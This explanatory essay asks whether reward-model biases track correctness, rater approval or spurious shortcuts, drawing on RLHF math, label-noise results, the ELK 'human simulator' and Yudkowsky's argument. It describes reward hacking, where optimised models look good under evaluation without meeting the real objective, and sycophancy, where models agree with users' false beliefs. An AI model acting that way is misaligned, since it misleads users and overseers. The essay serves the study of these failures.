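# Reward Model Biases: Flawed Estimates of Correctness or Predictions of Rater Approval?

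## Reward models, preference labels and surface biases

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer, then returns a single number, the reward. AI developers use it as a stand-in for human judgement. People compare pairs of answers, the network learns from their choices, and it then scores far more answers than anyone could read. Reward models are a core part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that ChatGPT made famous.

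Reward models often give higher rewards to answers that are long, confident, neatly formatted or in agreement with the user, even when the answers are wrong. These biases are well documented, but it is less clear what they show about the reward. It might be an estimate of correctness that still contains errors, in which case better data should help. It might instead be a fairly good prediction of what people approve of, even when they are mistaken. Or it might rest on cues that happened to accompany the preferred answers in training and that track neither truth nor approval.

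### From language model to reward model

A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. For each token it reads, it computes a long list of numbers called the hidden state, and its last layer converts that list into probabilities for the next token. To build a reward model, developers replace this last layer with a small new one, the reward head, which converts a hidden state into a single number, the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard design, in which the network reads the prompt and answer as one continuous text and the head uses the hidden state at the final token. The prompt and answer can therefore affect the reward only through that hidden state.

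A reward model usually starts as a capable chatbot. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents an open collection of human comparisons, describes reward models built on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Such a network already has a great deal of factual knowledge, but turning it into a reward model does not guarantee that the reward will depend on that knowledge.

Training then uses preference pairs. Each pair holds two answers to one prompt and a label recording which of them the rater chose. (A rater is whoever supplies the comparison: a crowdworker, an expert, a user or another AI model.) The usual way to learn from such pairs goes back to a statistical model of comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assigns each item a positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength. Writing the strengths as exponentials of the rewards gives

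P(A chosen over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average, over all pairs, of

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is about 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, about 0.13 when the chosen answer is 2 points ahead, and about 2.13 when it is 2 points behind. Developers commonly train on the data only once, because further passes tend to make the network memorise it.

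### What a difference in reward means

Rearranging the first formula gives the interpretation on which much of the later argument depends:

log [P(A chosen) / P(B chosen)] = r(A) − r(B).

The difference between two answers' rewards is the predicted log-odds that raters will choose the higher-scoring one. A gap of zero predicts an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that raters choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88%. A single reward means nothing by itself, since adding the same constant to both rewards leaves the prediction unchanged. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, interprets reward differences the same way. OpenAI's researchers fixed the arbitrary zero point by shifting the rewards so that human-written example answers averaged zero.

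Suppose 70 out of 100 raters choose answer A over answer B. The loss is then lowest when A's reward is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, above B's. This holds whether A is true or false, because truth isn't in the formula and can affect the reward only through the labels. In mathematics, for instance, developers can automatically build pairs with a correct solution as the chosen answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer. The same network and loss then produce a reward much closer to an estimate of correctness. Inspecting the architecture therefore can't reveal what a reward tracks, because that depends on what the labels recorded and what the network learned from them.

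*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts scalar reward models, which output only a number, with newer generative reward models, which write a critique of both answers before naming the better one.

### Who the raters are

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers at a time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that they agreed about 73% of the time. They had mostly not written the prompts they were judging, so they had to guess what the user wanted. When helpfulness conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, the researchers prioritized helpfulness during training and asked for the other two to come first only in the final evaluations. The reward model trained on these rankings therefore had a target that, even as specified, was not purely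 truth.

Chatbot users also sometimes act as raters, choosing the better of two answers or clicking a thumbs-up button under a single one. They are then judging answers to their own questions, and may have a stake in being right. Lambert lists as an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, whether the author of a prompt should also label the answers, given the risk of sycophancy. Sycophancy here means favouring an answer because it agrees with the user, even when the user is wrong.

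More and more comparisons come from AI models. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from an AI costs less than a cent. Developers prompt the AI rater much as they would instruct a person, and one widely used prompt includes an explicit instruction to ignore length. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data has little noise and a lot of bias. The claim about human data needs some qualification, because Lambert also traces sycophancy in preference data to the people who label it, and hiring more raters will not average out a tendency that most of them share.

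All these raters compare two responses without being told whether either is true. They may already know the answer, look it up, or judge by how the response reads, and the label does not record which they did. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out that the label shows which response won but not why. Both responses may be wrong, since the winner only had to seem better than the other. Raters often mark the strength of their preference on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers usually reduce this to a win or loss, so a slight preference for the smoother answer typically counts as much as a strong preference against one with a serious mistake.

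### Canberra, Sydney and four surface features

Suppose a user writes that Sydney is surely the capital of Australia and asks for confirmation. One answer is correct but hesitant, and reads in full, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Canberra." The other confidently gives the wrong answer. It opens with "Yes, you're absolutely right!", puts the word Sydney in bold, and continues for two tidy paragraphs about the harbour and the opera house.

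Raters who know Australia's capital, or take ten seconds to check, will choose Canberra. A hurried rater who shares the misconception may choose Sydney, and so may the user. If most raters pick Sydney, the pair is a conflict case, meaning that the raters' usual choice differs from the truth. Whether a pair is a conflict case depends on the raters, so reading the answers isn't enough to tell. Australia's capital is unusually easy to check, but conflict cases are more troubling in a long medical explanation or a proof, where checking takes an expert an afternoon.

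The two answers also differ in several surface features, which can change without affecting correctness. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters, and measures formatting and style by counting, for example, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the double asterisks that produce bold type. The Sydney answer has the higher count on all of these. Confidence is a little harder to count because it depends on the wording. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) vary it by writing an answer once as a flat statement and once with the hedge that the Canberra answer uses.

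Surface features can vary without making the answer any more or less correct. They can still be useful, because a longer answer may explain more and an honest hedge gives the reader information.

Unlike other surface biases, agreement with the user depends on both the answer and the prompt. "The capital is Canberra" agrees with a user who already believes it but contradicts one who believes the capital is Sydney. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, therefore distinguish agreement from sycophancy. They measure how far an answer endorses the user's stance, whether or not the stance is true, and count the endorsement as sycophantic only when the stance is false.

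If a reward model scores the Sydney answer higher than the Canberra answer, we can't infer much from that alone, because the answers differ in length, formatting, confidence, agreement with the user and truth. A surface bias is a change in reward that a surface feature causes when correctness is held fixed, so finding one requires changing one feature at a time. To test confidence, one can compare "The answer is Canberra" with a hedged version. To test agreement, one can keep both answers the same and change what the user said. The Bradley–Terry loss compares only answers to the same prompt, so rewards for different prompts may not share a zero point. The agreement test should therefore measure how much the difference in reward between the Canberra and Sydney answers changes when the user's remark changes.

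### Activations and linear probes

The discussion so far has covered only the number that the reward model outputs. Researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way to its output. The most convenient to use are those in the hidden state at the final token, which can be treated as a point, h, in a space with thousands of dimensions. A linear probe is a direction in this space, fitted to labelled examples, and researchers use h's position along it to estimate a property.

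Fein and colleagues use a simple recipe, the difference of means. Collect answers that have the property and answers that lack it, record the hidden state for each, and average each group to get m₊ and m₋. The probe is the direction from one average to the other, scaled to length one:

p = (m₊ − m₋) / ‖m₊ − m₋‖.

The probe scores a new answer by the dot product p·h, which measures how far the answer's hidden state h lies along the direction p. If the two groups used to build the probe are hedged answers and flat statements, p should separate hesitant answers from confident ones. The same method gives a probe for truth if the groups are true and false answers.

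A probe picks up whatever differs between the two groups, including unintended differences. The hedge in the Canberra answer adds several words, so a probe meant to detect hesitancy may partly detect length.

It also matters whether the reward depends on what the probe finds. When the reward head is a single linear layer, the reward is r = w·h + b, where w holds the head's weights and b is a constant. The probe's direction p contributes (p·h)(w·p) to the reward, so it contributes nothing if w·p is zero. The activations could therefore clearly encode that Canberra is the right answer along a direction that has no effect on the reward. One can test for this by replacing h with h − (p·h)p, which removes the direction, and measuring how much the rewards change.

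### What optimisation does with the difference

Biases in a reward model matter more because developers use its scores to choose and shape what another model produces. The simplest method is best-of-N, which samples N answers, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest reward. Rejection sampling then trains the chatbot on the highest-scoring answers. Full RLHF adjusts the chatbot's weights directly to raise the reward, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

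Shapira and colleagues work out how this affects a trait such as agreeing with a false belief. In the idealised version of RLHF, the probability of each answer is multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the optimisation, then rescaled so that the total is one. If a chatbot gives the Sydney answer 20% of the time and the Canberra answer otherwise, and the reward model scores Sydney 1 point higher, the Sydney answer rises to about 40% at β = 1 and about 83% at β = 3. Best-of-N behaves similarly, because Sydney wins if it appears at least once in the batch, which happens 59% of the time with four samples and 97% with sixteen. If the reward model scored Canberra higher instead, the same optimisation would nearly eliminate the error.

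Shapira and colleagues prove the general version. The trait becomes more common exactly when, across the original model's answers, having it correlates positively with the weight e^(βr). The trait can therefore become more common even if correct answers earn a higher average reward, because under strong optimisation a few wrong answers with exceptionally high rewards can dominate. If the original model never produces the false answer, optimisation cannot make that answer more common.

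Cases where correctness and rater approval differ deserve close attention even if they are rare in ordinary data, because optimisation pushes a model towards any answers that earn high reward, including those that please raters without being right. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a model that learns to look good under evaluation without meeting the real objective. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, because the chatbot may earn higher rewards on new prompts too, even though the reward no longer matches what its designers wanted.

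The remedy depends on why the Sydney answer scored well. If the reward model was estimating correctness and got it wrong, more and cleaner comparisons should make the Canberra answer score higher. If it was correctly predicting that its raters would choose Sydney, more comparisons from the same raters will make the model better at finding answers that fool them.

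## What each reading of the biases predicts

Each explanation for a high-scoring Sydney answer can stretch to fit almost any result, so a reading is only worth testing if it rules something out. Someone who thinks the reward estimates correctness can blame every mistake on data that wasn't yet good enough. If the model gives a high score to a correct answer that its raters disapprove of, someone who thinks the reward predicts approval can say they would have approved on reflection. And almost any error can be called a shortcut if nobody has to name the shortcut beforehand.

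The correctness reading treats the reward as a flawed estimate of whether the answer is right, which better data can improve. Both readings predict that the biases would shrink if the labels were always true, but they differ over labels from the raters that developers already have. On the correctness reading, a reward model trained on those labels should be right more often than the raters are, and more of their labels should make it more accurate still. The reading fails if the reward matches the raters' judgments in cases where the raters are wrong, and does so more reliably as labels accumulate.

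The approval reading treats the reward as a prediction of what the raters who supplied the labels would choose, mistakes included, given the same time and tools. If 55% of them prefer an answer with bold headings to the same answer without them, the headings should add log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, to the reward. The reading fails if the model's biases are much larger or smaller than the raters', or if the model regularly picks the correct answer where they don't.

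On the shortcut reading, the reward model relies on features that merely correlated with the labels in training. Suppose longer answers usually won in training because they explained more. A model that relies on length would still give a high score to an answer that repeats one sentence five times, even though the repetition explains nothing more and would annoy most raters. If the reward falls when the raters' opinion falls, the model is not using length as a shortcut.

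Raters take shortcuts too, which makes the last two readings easy to confuse. If raters like length for its own sake, a reward model that favours length is correctly predicting their approval. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes two methods that weakened the link between reward and length. Both also made the model worse at predicting preferences overall and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer, so at least part of the length bias accurately predicted approval. Different readings can also be right about different features of the same model, so it makes sense to test them one feature at a time.

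### What a reward could refer to

People who disagree about what a reward "refers to" may be talking about different things. They may mean the training target (the pattern of scores that would give the lowest loss), the model's behaviour (what the score follows on new cases), or the internal computation (what the network computes in producing the score).

A reward model trained to match raters' choices might still score new geography questions by whether the answers are true, because the network learned the world's capitals from its original training text and the labels mostly rewarded correct answers. Another model might also score every capital correctly, but do so by predicting the judgments of raters who happen to know their capitals. The two models would score answers differently only on questions their raters get wrong. Knowing a model's training target therefore isn't enough to predict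 how it will behave, and good behaviour on easy questions doesn't show how it computes its score.

### Deriving the training target

The training target is the easiest to pin down. Take one pair of answers, and let p be the share of raters who choose A over B. Write d for the gap r(A) − r(B). Averaged over many labels, the Bradley–Terry loss for this pair is

L(d) = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d)).

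The slope of this curve is σ(d) − p. While the predicted probability σ(d) is below p, the slope is negative and a wider gap lowers the loss. Once σ(d) passes p, a wider gap raises it. The minimum therefore lies where σ(d) = p, which gives

d = log[p / (1 − p)].

With unlimited labels, the observed share of choices converges to p. A model that can set the gap for every pair freely will then reproduce the raters' log-odds exactly.

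Even a very flexible reward model can't match raters' preferences when those preferences form a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) describes three answers for which two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. This can happen even when each rater is perfectly consistent. To match these preferences, the reward would have to fall by log 2, or 0.69, from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. But each answer has only one reward, so the three differences must add up to zero. If the three pairs are equally common, the model fits the preferences best by giving all three answers the same reward.

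Dong and colleagues show that the loss above the theoretical minimum splits exactly into two parts. The first arises when the network's internal representation lumps together answers that raters distinguish, and the second when the pooled choices fit no single set of scores. A richer representation shrinks the first part but can enlarge the second by exposing more circles in the pooled choices. The approval reading is therefore compatible with some mismatch with the raters, and an imperfect fit alone is not enough to refute it.

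### Random and systematic errors

Suppose that on some pair 90% of raters prefer the right answer. The target gap is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20 in favour of the right answer. Now suppose that misclicks flip 20% of the labels at random. The right answer keeps 80% of its 90% and picks up 20% of the other 10%, so 74% of the labels favour it:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

The gap falls to log(0.74/0.26), or 1.05. The model now favours the right answer less strongly but still ranks it first. In general, if a share f of labels flips at random, a vote share of p is recorded as ½ + (1 − 2f)(p − ½). As long as f is below one half, random flips move the vote towards an even split but not past it.

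Results from experiments with deliberately corrupted labels roughly follow this pattern. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model trained with a quarter of its labels replaced with random ones scored 80.4% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The score was 75.7% with half the labels replaced and 72.2% with three-quarters replaced. It fell close to chance, at 53.2%, only when every label was random. Scores dropped more on the harder chat questions and the reasoning questions than on the rest.

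Real datasets may contain a lot of noise. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the noise rate at 3.58% in HelpSteer (about 28,000 human judgements) and 38.97% in HH-RLHF (more than 320,000). If the higher figure were all random flips, a 90% majority for the right answer would shrink to about 59%, and the gap to 0.36. The signal would be weak but would still favour the right answer. However, the figure probably shouldn't be treated as all random flips, because preference labels are subjective. A label that an algorithm flags as noise may record a real disagreement, or a mistake that many raters share.

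Shared mistakes, by contrast, do not average out as labels accumulate. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the wrong answer. The target gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 in favor of the wrong answer, however many labels the developers collect. More labels also make the right answer less likely to win the majority by chance. With eleven independent labels, the wrong answer wins about 75% of the time, and with 101 it wins about 98% of the time.

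*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) distinguishes errors that scatter around a stable preference, which act like noise, from persistent shifts in one direction, which survive averaging even if no rater influences another. For example, raters who share the misconception that Sydney is Australia's capital don't have to talk to each other to pick it. If their errors are also correlated, each extra label adds less information, but that is a separate problem. The paper is mainly about stress, and proposes that long or distressing work shifts may change what raters reward. It offers this as a hypothesis to test, so it supports the general argument about systematic error more than the claim that stress causes it.

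Even raters' inconsistency, which looks like noise, may push ratings in one direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from human feedback data. This reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Purely random inconsistency would be much less likely to have this effect. Because there may be no agreed truth about harm, these results don't show how often raters share factual mistakes. For agreement with the user, Shapira and colleagues prove that in the idealised case the sign of the raters' bias determines which way the reward shifts.

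### Why a limited model might beat its raters

So far the arithmetic supports the approval reading, but it applies to a model that can fit each pair separately. Such a model would have no basis for scoring pairs it hadn't seen. A real reward model has to find rules that cover many pairs, and it starts from a network that already contains a great deal of knowledge. Perhaps such a network can easily learn the rule "the right answer wins" from questions raters judge well, and then apply it to questions they judge badly.

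Suppose 95% of training pairs are ordinary questions on which 90% of raters choose correctly, and 5% are conflict cases on which only 40% do. Overall, 87.5% of labels favour the right answer. A network that can tell which answer is right, but not which pairs are conflict cases, does best by scoring the right answer higher by log(0.875/0.125), or about 1.95, on every pair. It therefore favours the right answer even on the conflict cases, where 60% of the labels were wrong.

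A network that could also recognise the conflict cases would give the right answer an advantage of 2.20 on ordinary questions and a disadvantage of 0.41 on conflict cases. This would reduce the average training loss from 0.377 to 0.342, or about 9%. The benefit is modest because conflict cases are rare, but it applies to the whole dataset, and more data makes the pattern easier to detect. The correctness reading would therefore hold for a model that can't anticipate its raters' mistakes, but training would push a more capable model towards the approval reading.

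Whether the network learns the raters' mistakes depends largely on whether those mistakes follow a pattern. If one rater misremembers a date and another misreads a graph, there may be no rule to learn that is simpler than a list of exceptions. If raters reliably overrate answers that sound confident or agree with them, the rule is simple and the network will probably learn it. Unfortunately, the well-known surface biases follow simple rules like these.

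### The direct translator and the human simulator

Few writers defend the correctness reading outright. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) perhaps comes closest, though most of the report then looks for ways the hope might fail. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI operates complicated machinery and predicts what the camera will show, and people choose among its plans by looking at the predicted footage. Some plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The footage would look fine, but the AI's prediction would depend on the tampering, so in some sense the AI would know about it.

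The obvious remedy is to add a second output, the "reporter", to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train the reporter on simple cases whose answers they are sure of, and hope that it still answers truthfully in cases they can't follow. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the network already represents what is going on and the most natural way to answer may be to translate that into human terms. They call a reporter that does this the direct translator.

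But another reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the human simulator, would do equally well in training. It predicts what a person watching the predicted footage would conclude and gives that as its answer. The direct translator instead reports what people should believe given what the network knows. The two agree on simple cases, but if the camera shows a diamond that isn't there and the question is whether the diamond is present, the translator answers no and the simulator answers yes.

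Like the reporter, a reward head is a small addition to a network that already has knowledge, and it is trained on people's judgements. Under the correctness reading, it would work something like the direct translator, and under the approval reading, something like the human simulator. But preference labels record which answer someone liked better, whereas the reporter's labels are answers to a question of fact, so there is less reason to hope that a reward head will work like the direct translator.

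If the people labelling the simple cases never make mistakes, both reporters have the same loss, and the outcome depends on which one training finds more easily. Christiano and colleagues do not think training is sure to produce the translator, because for a large enough network, translating everything it knows might be more complex than imitating a person. Similarly, predicting whether a hurried rater will like a long proof could take much less work than checking every step.

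The simulator fits the labels better than the translator once they contain systematic mistakes, because it can copy those mistakes and the translator can't. But if training already favors the translator when the data is perfect, it should still do so when there is a small amount of error. Christiano and colleagues call the tolerable amount a margin of error. They argue that if 10,000 examples were enough to teach the translator, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be safe. Their suggestions for staying within the margin include counting an answer as wrong only when people are confident, having an AI critic point out what they may have missed, and rechecking labels that have an unusual influence on the result. Ordinary preference data has an error rate far above one in 10,000, though its random errors matter less here, since a simulator can't predict a misclick.

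Using better-informed labellers only partly helps to tell the two readings apart. Christiano and colleagues consider letting the person who operated the vault label the footage, since that person knows about tricks that an observer would miss. A simulator of the ordinary observer would then fail in training. But a simulator of a more careful observer, who checks for every trick a person could think of, would pass and would fail only on tricks beyond human understanding. Similarly, a reward model that improves when experts replace crowdworkers may have become better at finding the truth, or it may now be predicting what experts will approve of.

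The report uses a worst-case method, in which any possible counterexample counts, however unlikely, because the goal is a training method that works for any future system. It shows that training on reliable labels doesn't guarantee a direct translator, but people who cite it as evidence that today's reward models are human simulators overstate its result.

### Yudkowsky's argument from predictable errors

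In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) had already argued that an AI trained on human labels has a strong tendency to learn what the rater will approve. In his example, one person places objects in front of an AI's webcam and another presses a button on seeing a strawberry. We want the AI to learn about strawberries, but the strawberry is only one link in the causal chain that leads through the second person's perception and judgement to the button press. A concept from later in the chain will fit the labels at least as well, because it also covers the cases where something went wrong along the way. For example, "whatever makes this person think of a strawberry" covers both real strawberries and a plastic one that fools the person into pressing the button.

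Taken to its conclusion, this argument implies that a reward model's best target is the recorded click rather than the rater's approval, which is only the main cause of the click. If someone labeling images slips and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry, the most accurate account of the labels has to include the slip. This hardly matters for ordinary misclicks, but it could matter if, say, an annotation website made the left-hand button easier to press.

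Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies the point to human feedback in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. He writes that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best explanation of their answers will also predict those errors. He adds that this is a fact about the world the AI is learning from, not a flaw in any particular AI. A better learner therefore won't fix the problem and, if anything, will find the errors sooner.

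This is hard to dispute as a claim about the training target, and the log-odds derivation leads to the same answer, but it is weaker as a claim about what an actual network computes. According to the same MIRI list, training on an exact loss function does not put that function inside the network, just as evolution selected humans for leaving descendants without making us care about that above all. If so, training a network to predict raters could equally produce a bundle of shortcuts, or even something like a sense of correctness, instead of a model of raters. Yudkowsky's pessimism about alignment draws on both the claim about the target and the claim about the network, but the second weakens the case for reading a reward model as a predictor of rater approval, which the first supports.

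In his 2016 article, he also says he thinks the problem may be manageable with machine learning. The AI favors the psychological concept only if it understands the rater well enough, so it may learn about strawberries before it learns about the person with the button. He suggests limiting the complexity of the strawberry concept, or confining everything the AI learns about the rater to a separate part of its model. He worries, though, that a very capable system would return to the more accurate concept.

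### Biases as spurious correlations

Engineers who try to remove these biases usually assume something closer to the shortcut reading. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) suppose that two sets of hidden variables underlie each text. The spurious set covers things like length and sycophancy, and the other reflects the preferences that developers intended to capture. They prove that, under their assumptions, the non-spurious variables can be recovered from data, and they train the reward model on those. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also uses length and sycophancy as examples of spurious attributes.

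Calling a feature spurious can mean that it doesn't make an answer better, which is a fair description of flattery and padding. It can also mean that the feature accompanied the raters' choices without influencing them, which needs evidence. If raters choose an answer because it flatters the user, the flattery caused the label, and a perfect model of the raters would include that effect. Removing the effect may still be right, but the developers would then be overruling their raters and should probably say so.

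*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) uses both readings. It explains sycophancy by supposing that annotators systematically reward answers that confirm what the user said, which is the approval reading. Its experiment artificially links the phrase "Yes, you are right." to correct answers and shows that its method reduces how often the trained model uses the phrase. This is a good test of whether the method can remove a planted shortcut, but real raters who like to hear that they are right pose a different problem, because in their labels the phrase is correlated with approval even when the answer is wrong.

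The shortcut reading has an advantage when a bias changes direction. In the 2026 paper on factored representations, ordinary reward models gave lower scores to longer answers in mathematical reasoning, whereas length usually raises the reward in general chat. A uniform preference for length among raters can't explain both results. Perhaps longer solutions were more often wrong in the mathematical data and the models learned that correlation. But raters might also like detail in a travel guide and dislike it in a proof, so deciding between the two readings would still require asking the raters.

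### Why mistakes do not settle the question

A reward model's apparent mistakes, such as scoring Sydney above Canberra, may not be good evidence that it measures correctness. Philosophers ran into trouble with this kind of inference when they tried to explain why a symbol in the mind means one thing and not another. One simple theory is that a symbol means whatever causes it. Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, considers a symbol that seems to mean "horse" but is one day caused by a cow that looks very like a horse. The theory can't count this as a mistake, as we would like to, because it implies that the symbol means "horse or cow".

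According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, the best-known form of this difficulty is the disjunction problem, which goes back to a 1984 paper by Jerry Fodor. If a symbol appears in response to horses and sometimes to cows at night, it could mean "horse" and sometimes be wrong, or it could mean "horse or cow at night" and always be right. A reward model's scores could likewise track correctness with some errors, or track whether an answer is correct or convincing to these raters, with no errors. We can call Sydney's score an error only after deciding what the score was supposed to track.

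On one proposed solution, the symbol means "horse" because only horses set it off under good conditions, such as in daylight and at close range. For a reward model, good conditions would be easy questions that raters have time to check. But truth and approval coincide on those questions, so the scores fit both readings.

Another solution is to determine what the symbol represents by what it was selected for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* discusses Fred Dretske's case of ocean bacteria whose tiny internal magnets steer them down towards the low-oxygen sediment they need to survive. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria follow it up to their deaths. Their selection history doesn't settle whether the magnets have misrepresented where the safe sediment is or correctly indicated magnetic north, because the bacteria found the sediment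 by following magnetic north. Training a reward model on easy questions leaves the same ambiguity, because the model chose what was true by choosing what raters approve. Once the training data includes conflict cases, the history favours the reading that the model represents approval.

Fodor's own solution is that cows set off the "horse" symbol only because horses do, while horses would set it off even if cows never did. This suggests an experiment on reward models. If a model rewards convincing falsehoods only because it rewards true answers, then making the network insensitive to truth should also stop it rewarding the falsehoods, and making it insensitive to polish should leave the reward for truth intact. Boghossian raises a difficulty for Fodor that also applies to reward models. A horse sets off the symbol only through how it looks, so one could argue that everything depends on appearances.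 Similarly, truth can affect a reward model only through the words on the page and what the network has already learned. According to the encyclopedia's entry on causal theories, philosophers have not agreed on any solution.

### Predictions for five tests

Developers can separate truth, approval and surface features in practice, and see which one the reward follows, without waiting for that agreement. The table shows what each reading predicts in its pure form.

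Collecting more labels from the same raters is informative only if the kinds of prompts and answers stay the same, because a shortcut that predicted the old labels may fail on new kinds of pairs. Better-informed raters should help on almost any reading, so the most useful evidence comes from the questions they still get wrong. Interventions inside the network can provide evidence about its internal computation that behaviour alone can't, but only if the directions being changed really represent truth or the surface feature.

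| Test | Correctness reading | Approval reading | Shortcut reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the model's bias against the raters' own bias | Smaller than the raters' bias, because the reward stays closer to the truth than the labels do | About the same for each feature, measured in log-odds | No fixed relation; it may be much larger or point the other way |
| Conflict cases | The right answer scores higher more often than raters choose it | The raters' usual choice scores higher, by roughly their log-odds | The answer with the favoured feature scores higher, whether or not it is true or popular |
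| More labels from the same raters | Bias shrinks and accuracy on conflict cases rises | Bias settles at the raters' own level and shared mistakes become firmer | Little change if the new pairs contain the same correlations |
| Better-informed raters | Accuracy improves, including on questions that the new raters still get wrong | Scores move to the new raters' choices and copy their remaining mistakes | Bias shrinks only if the new labels break the link with the feature |
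| Internal interventions | Removing a truth direction makes right answers lose their advantage, even where raters would miss the truth | Removing a truth direction matters only where raters can recognise the truth | Removing the feature's direction removes the bias; removing a truth direction changes little |

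## Measuring biases with correctness held fixed

To compare a reward model's bias with its raters' bias, we must first measure the model's own bias. For a surface feature, this means averaging the difference in reward over many pairs of answers that are identical except for that feature. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) explain in *RATE* why it is misleading to simply compare the average reward of answers that have the feature with that of answers that lack it. If the gloomy answers in a dataset also contain more typos, a reward model that penalizes typos will seem to penalize gloom.

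A fixed template can produce pairs of answers that differ only in hedging. To vary length, researchers usually ask a language model to rewrite the answer, but the model rarely changes only what they asked it to change. Reber and colleagues demonstrated this problem by adding typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asking GPT-4o to rewrite each review so that opening vowels became consonants and vice versa. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, so comparing the originals with the rewrites made it look as if the reward model disliked opening vowels.

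Reber and colleagues have GPT-4o rewrite each response twice, first to change the feature being tested and then to restore it, and they compare the two rewrites. When they added typos to the original text, both rewrites had clean spelling, and the estimated effect of an opening vowel stayed near zero however many typos they had added. The method assumes that GPT-4o makes the same kinds of unintended change in both directions, and that these changes affect the reward independently of the feature. On several leading reward models, it gave much smaller effects for length than simple averages did. The researchers suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of poor measurement.

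A second safeguard is to use only questions on which the reward model ranks the right answer first when the cue is absent. If a model doesn't know that Australia's capital is Canberra rather than Sydney, ranking Sydney first after a user suggests it could reflect ignorance or reasonable deference. A model that ranks four options at random would still pass this filter on a quarter of questions.

### Five reward models

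Fein and colleagues applied this approach to five reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and were trained with the same pipeline, but from different language models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-0.6B. The Llama version led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time of the study. The other two were AllenAI's reward model, also built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa. Most of the questions came from four benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (57 academic subjects), PlausibleQA (factual questions with plausible wrong answers) and BigBench (a mixture of reasoning tasks).

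| Reward model | Short right solution beats a wrong one | Long right solution beats a wrong one | Accuracy lost when the right answer carries a hedge | User's wrong suggestion wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% |
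| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% |

### Length, in both directions

For the length test, Fein and colleagues had a language model attempt each GSM8K problem 100 times. For each problem, they kept one right and one wrong solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words, then had the same model expand the right one to about 477 words without changing its answer. If length made no difference, a reward model would choose the right solution over the wrong one equally often whether or not the right one had been expanded.

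DeBERTa picked the correct solution about half the time when it was short, no better than chance, but 84% of the time when it was long. The second figure alone would suggest that it was good at mathematics. The four newer models were less accurate when the correct solution was long, and the accuracy of AllenAI's model fell by 25 percentage points. Their developers had curated the training data to discourage a preference for length and seem to have overcorrected. However, the expanded solutions contain about 300 extra words of explanation, so a reward model might also have scored them lower because of a clumsy or mistaken step in the added text.

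Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) observed in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that attempts to remove length bias often overcorrect. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* gives an example from RM-Bench, another test of reward models. The model FsfairX was right 88% of the time when the better answer was more stylish and 50% when it was plainer. Subtracting the estimated contribution of length changed these figures to 60% and 80%. Overall accuracy stayed at 71%, so a developer who looked only at that would have missed that the bias had reversed.

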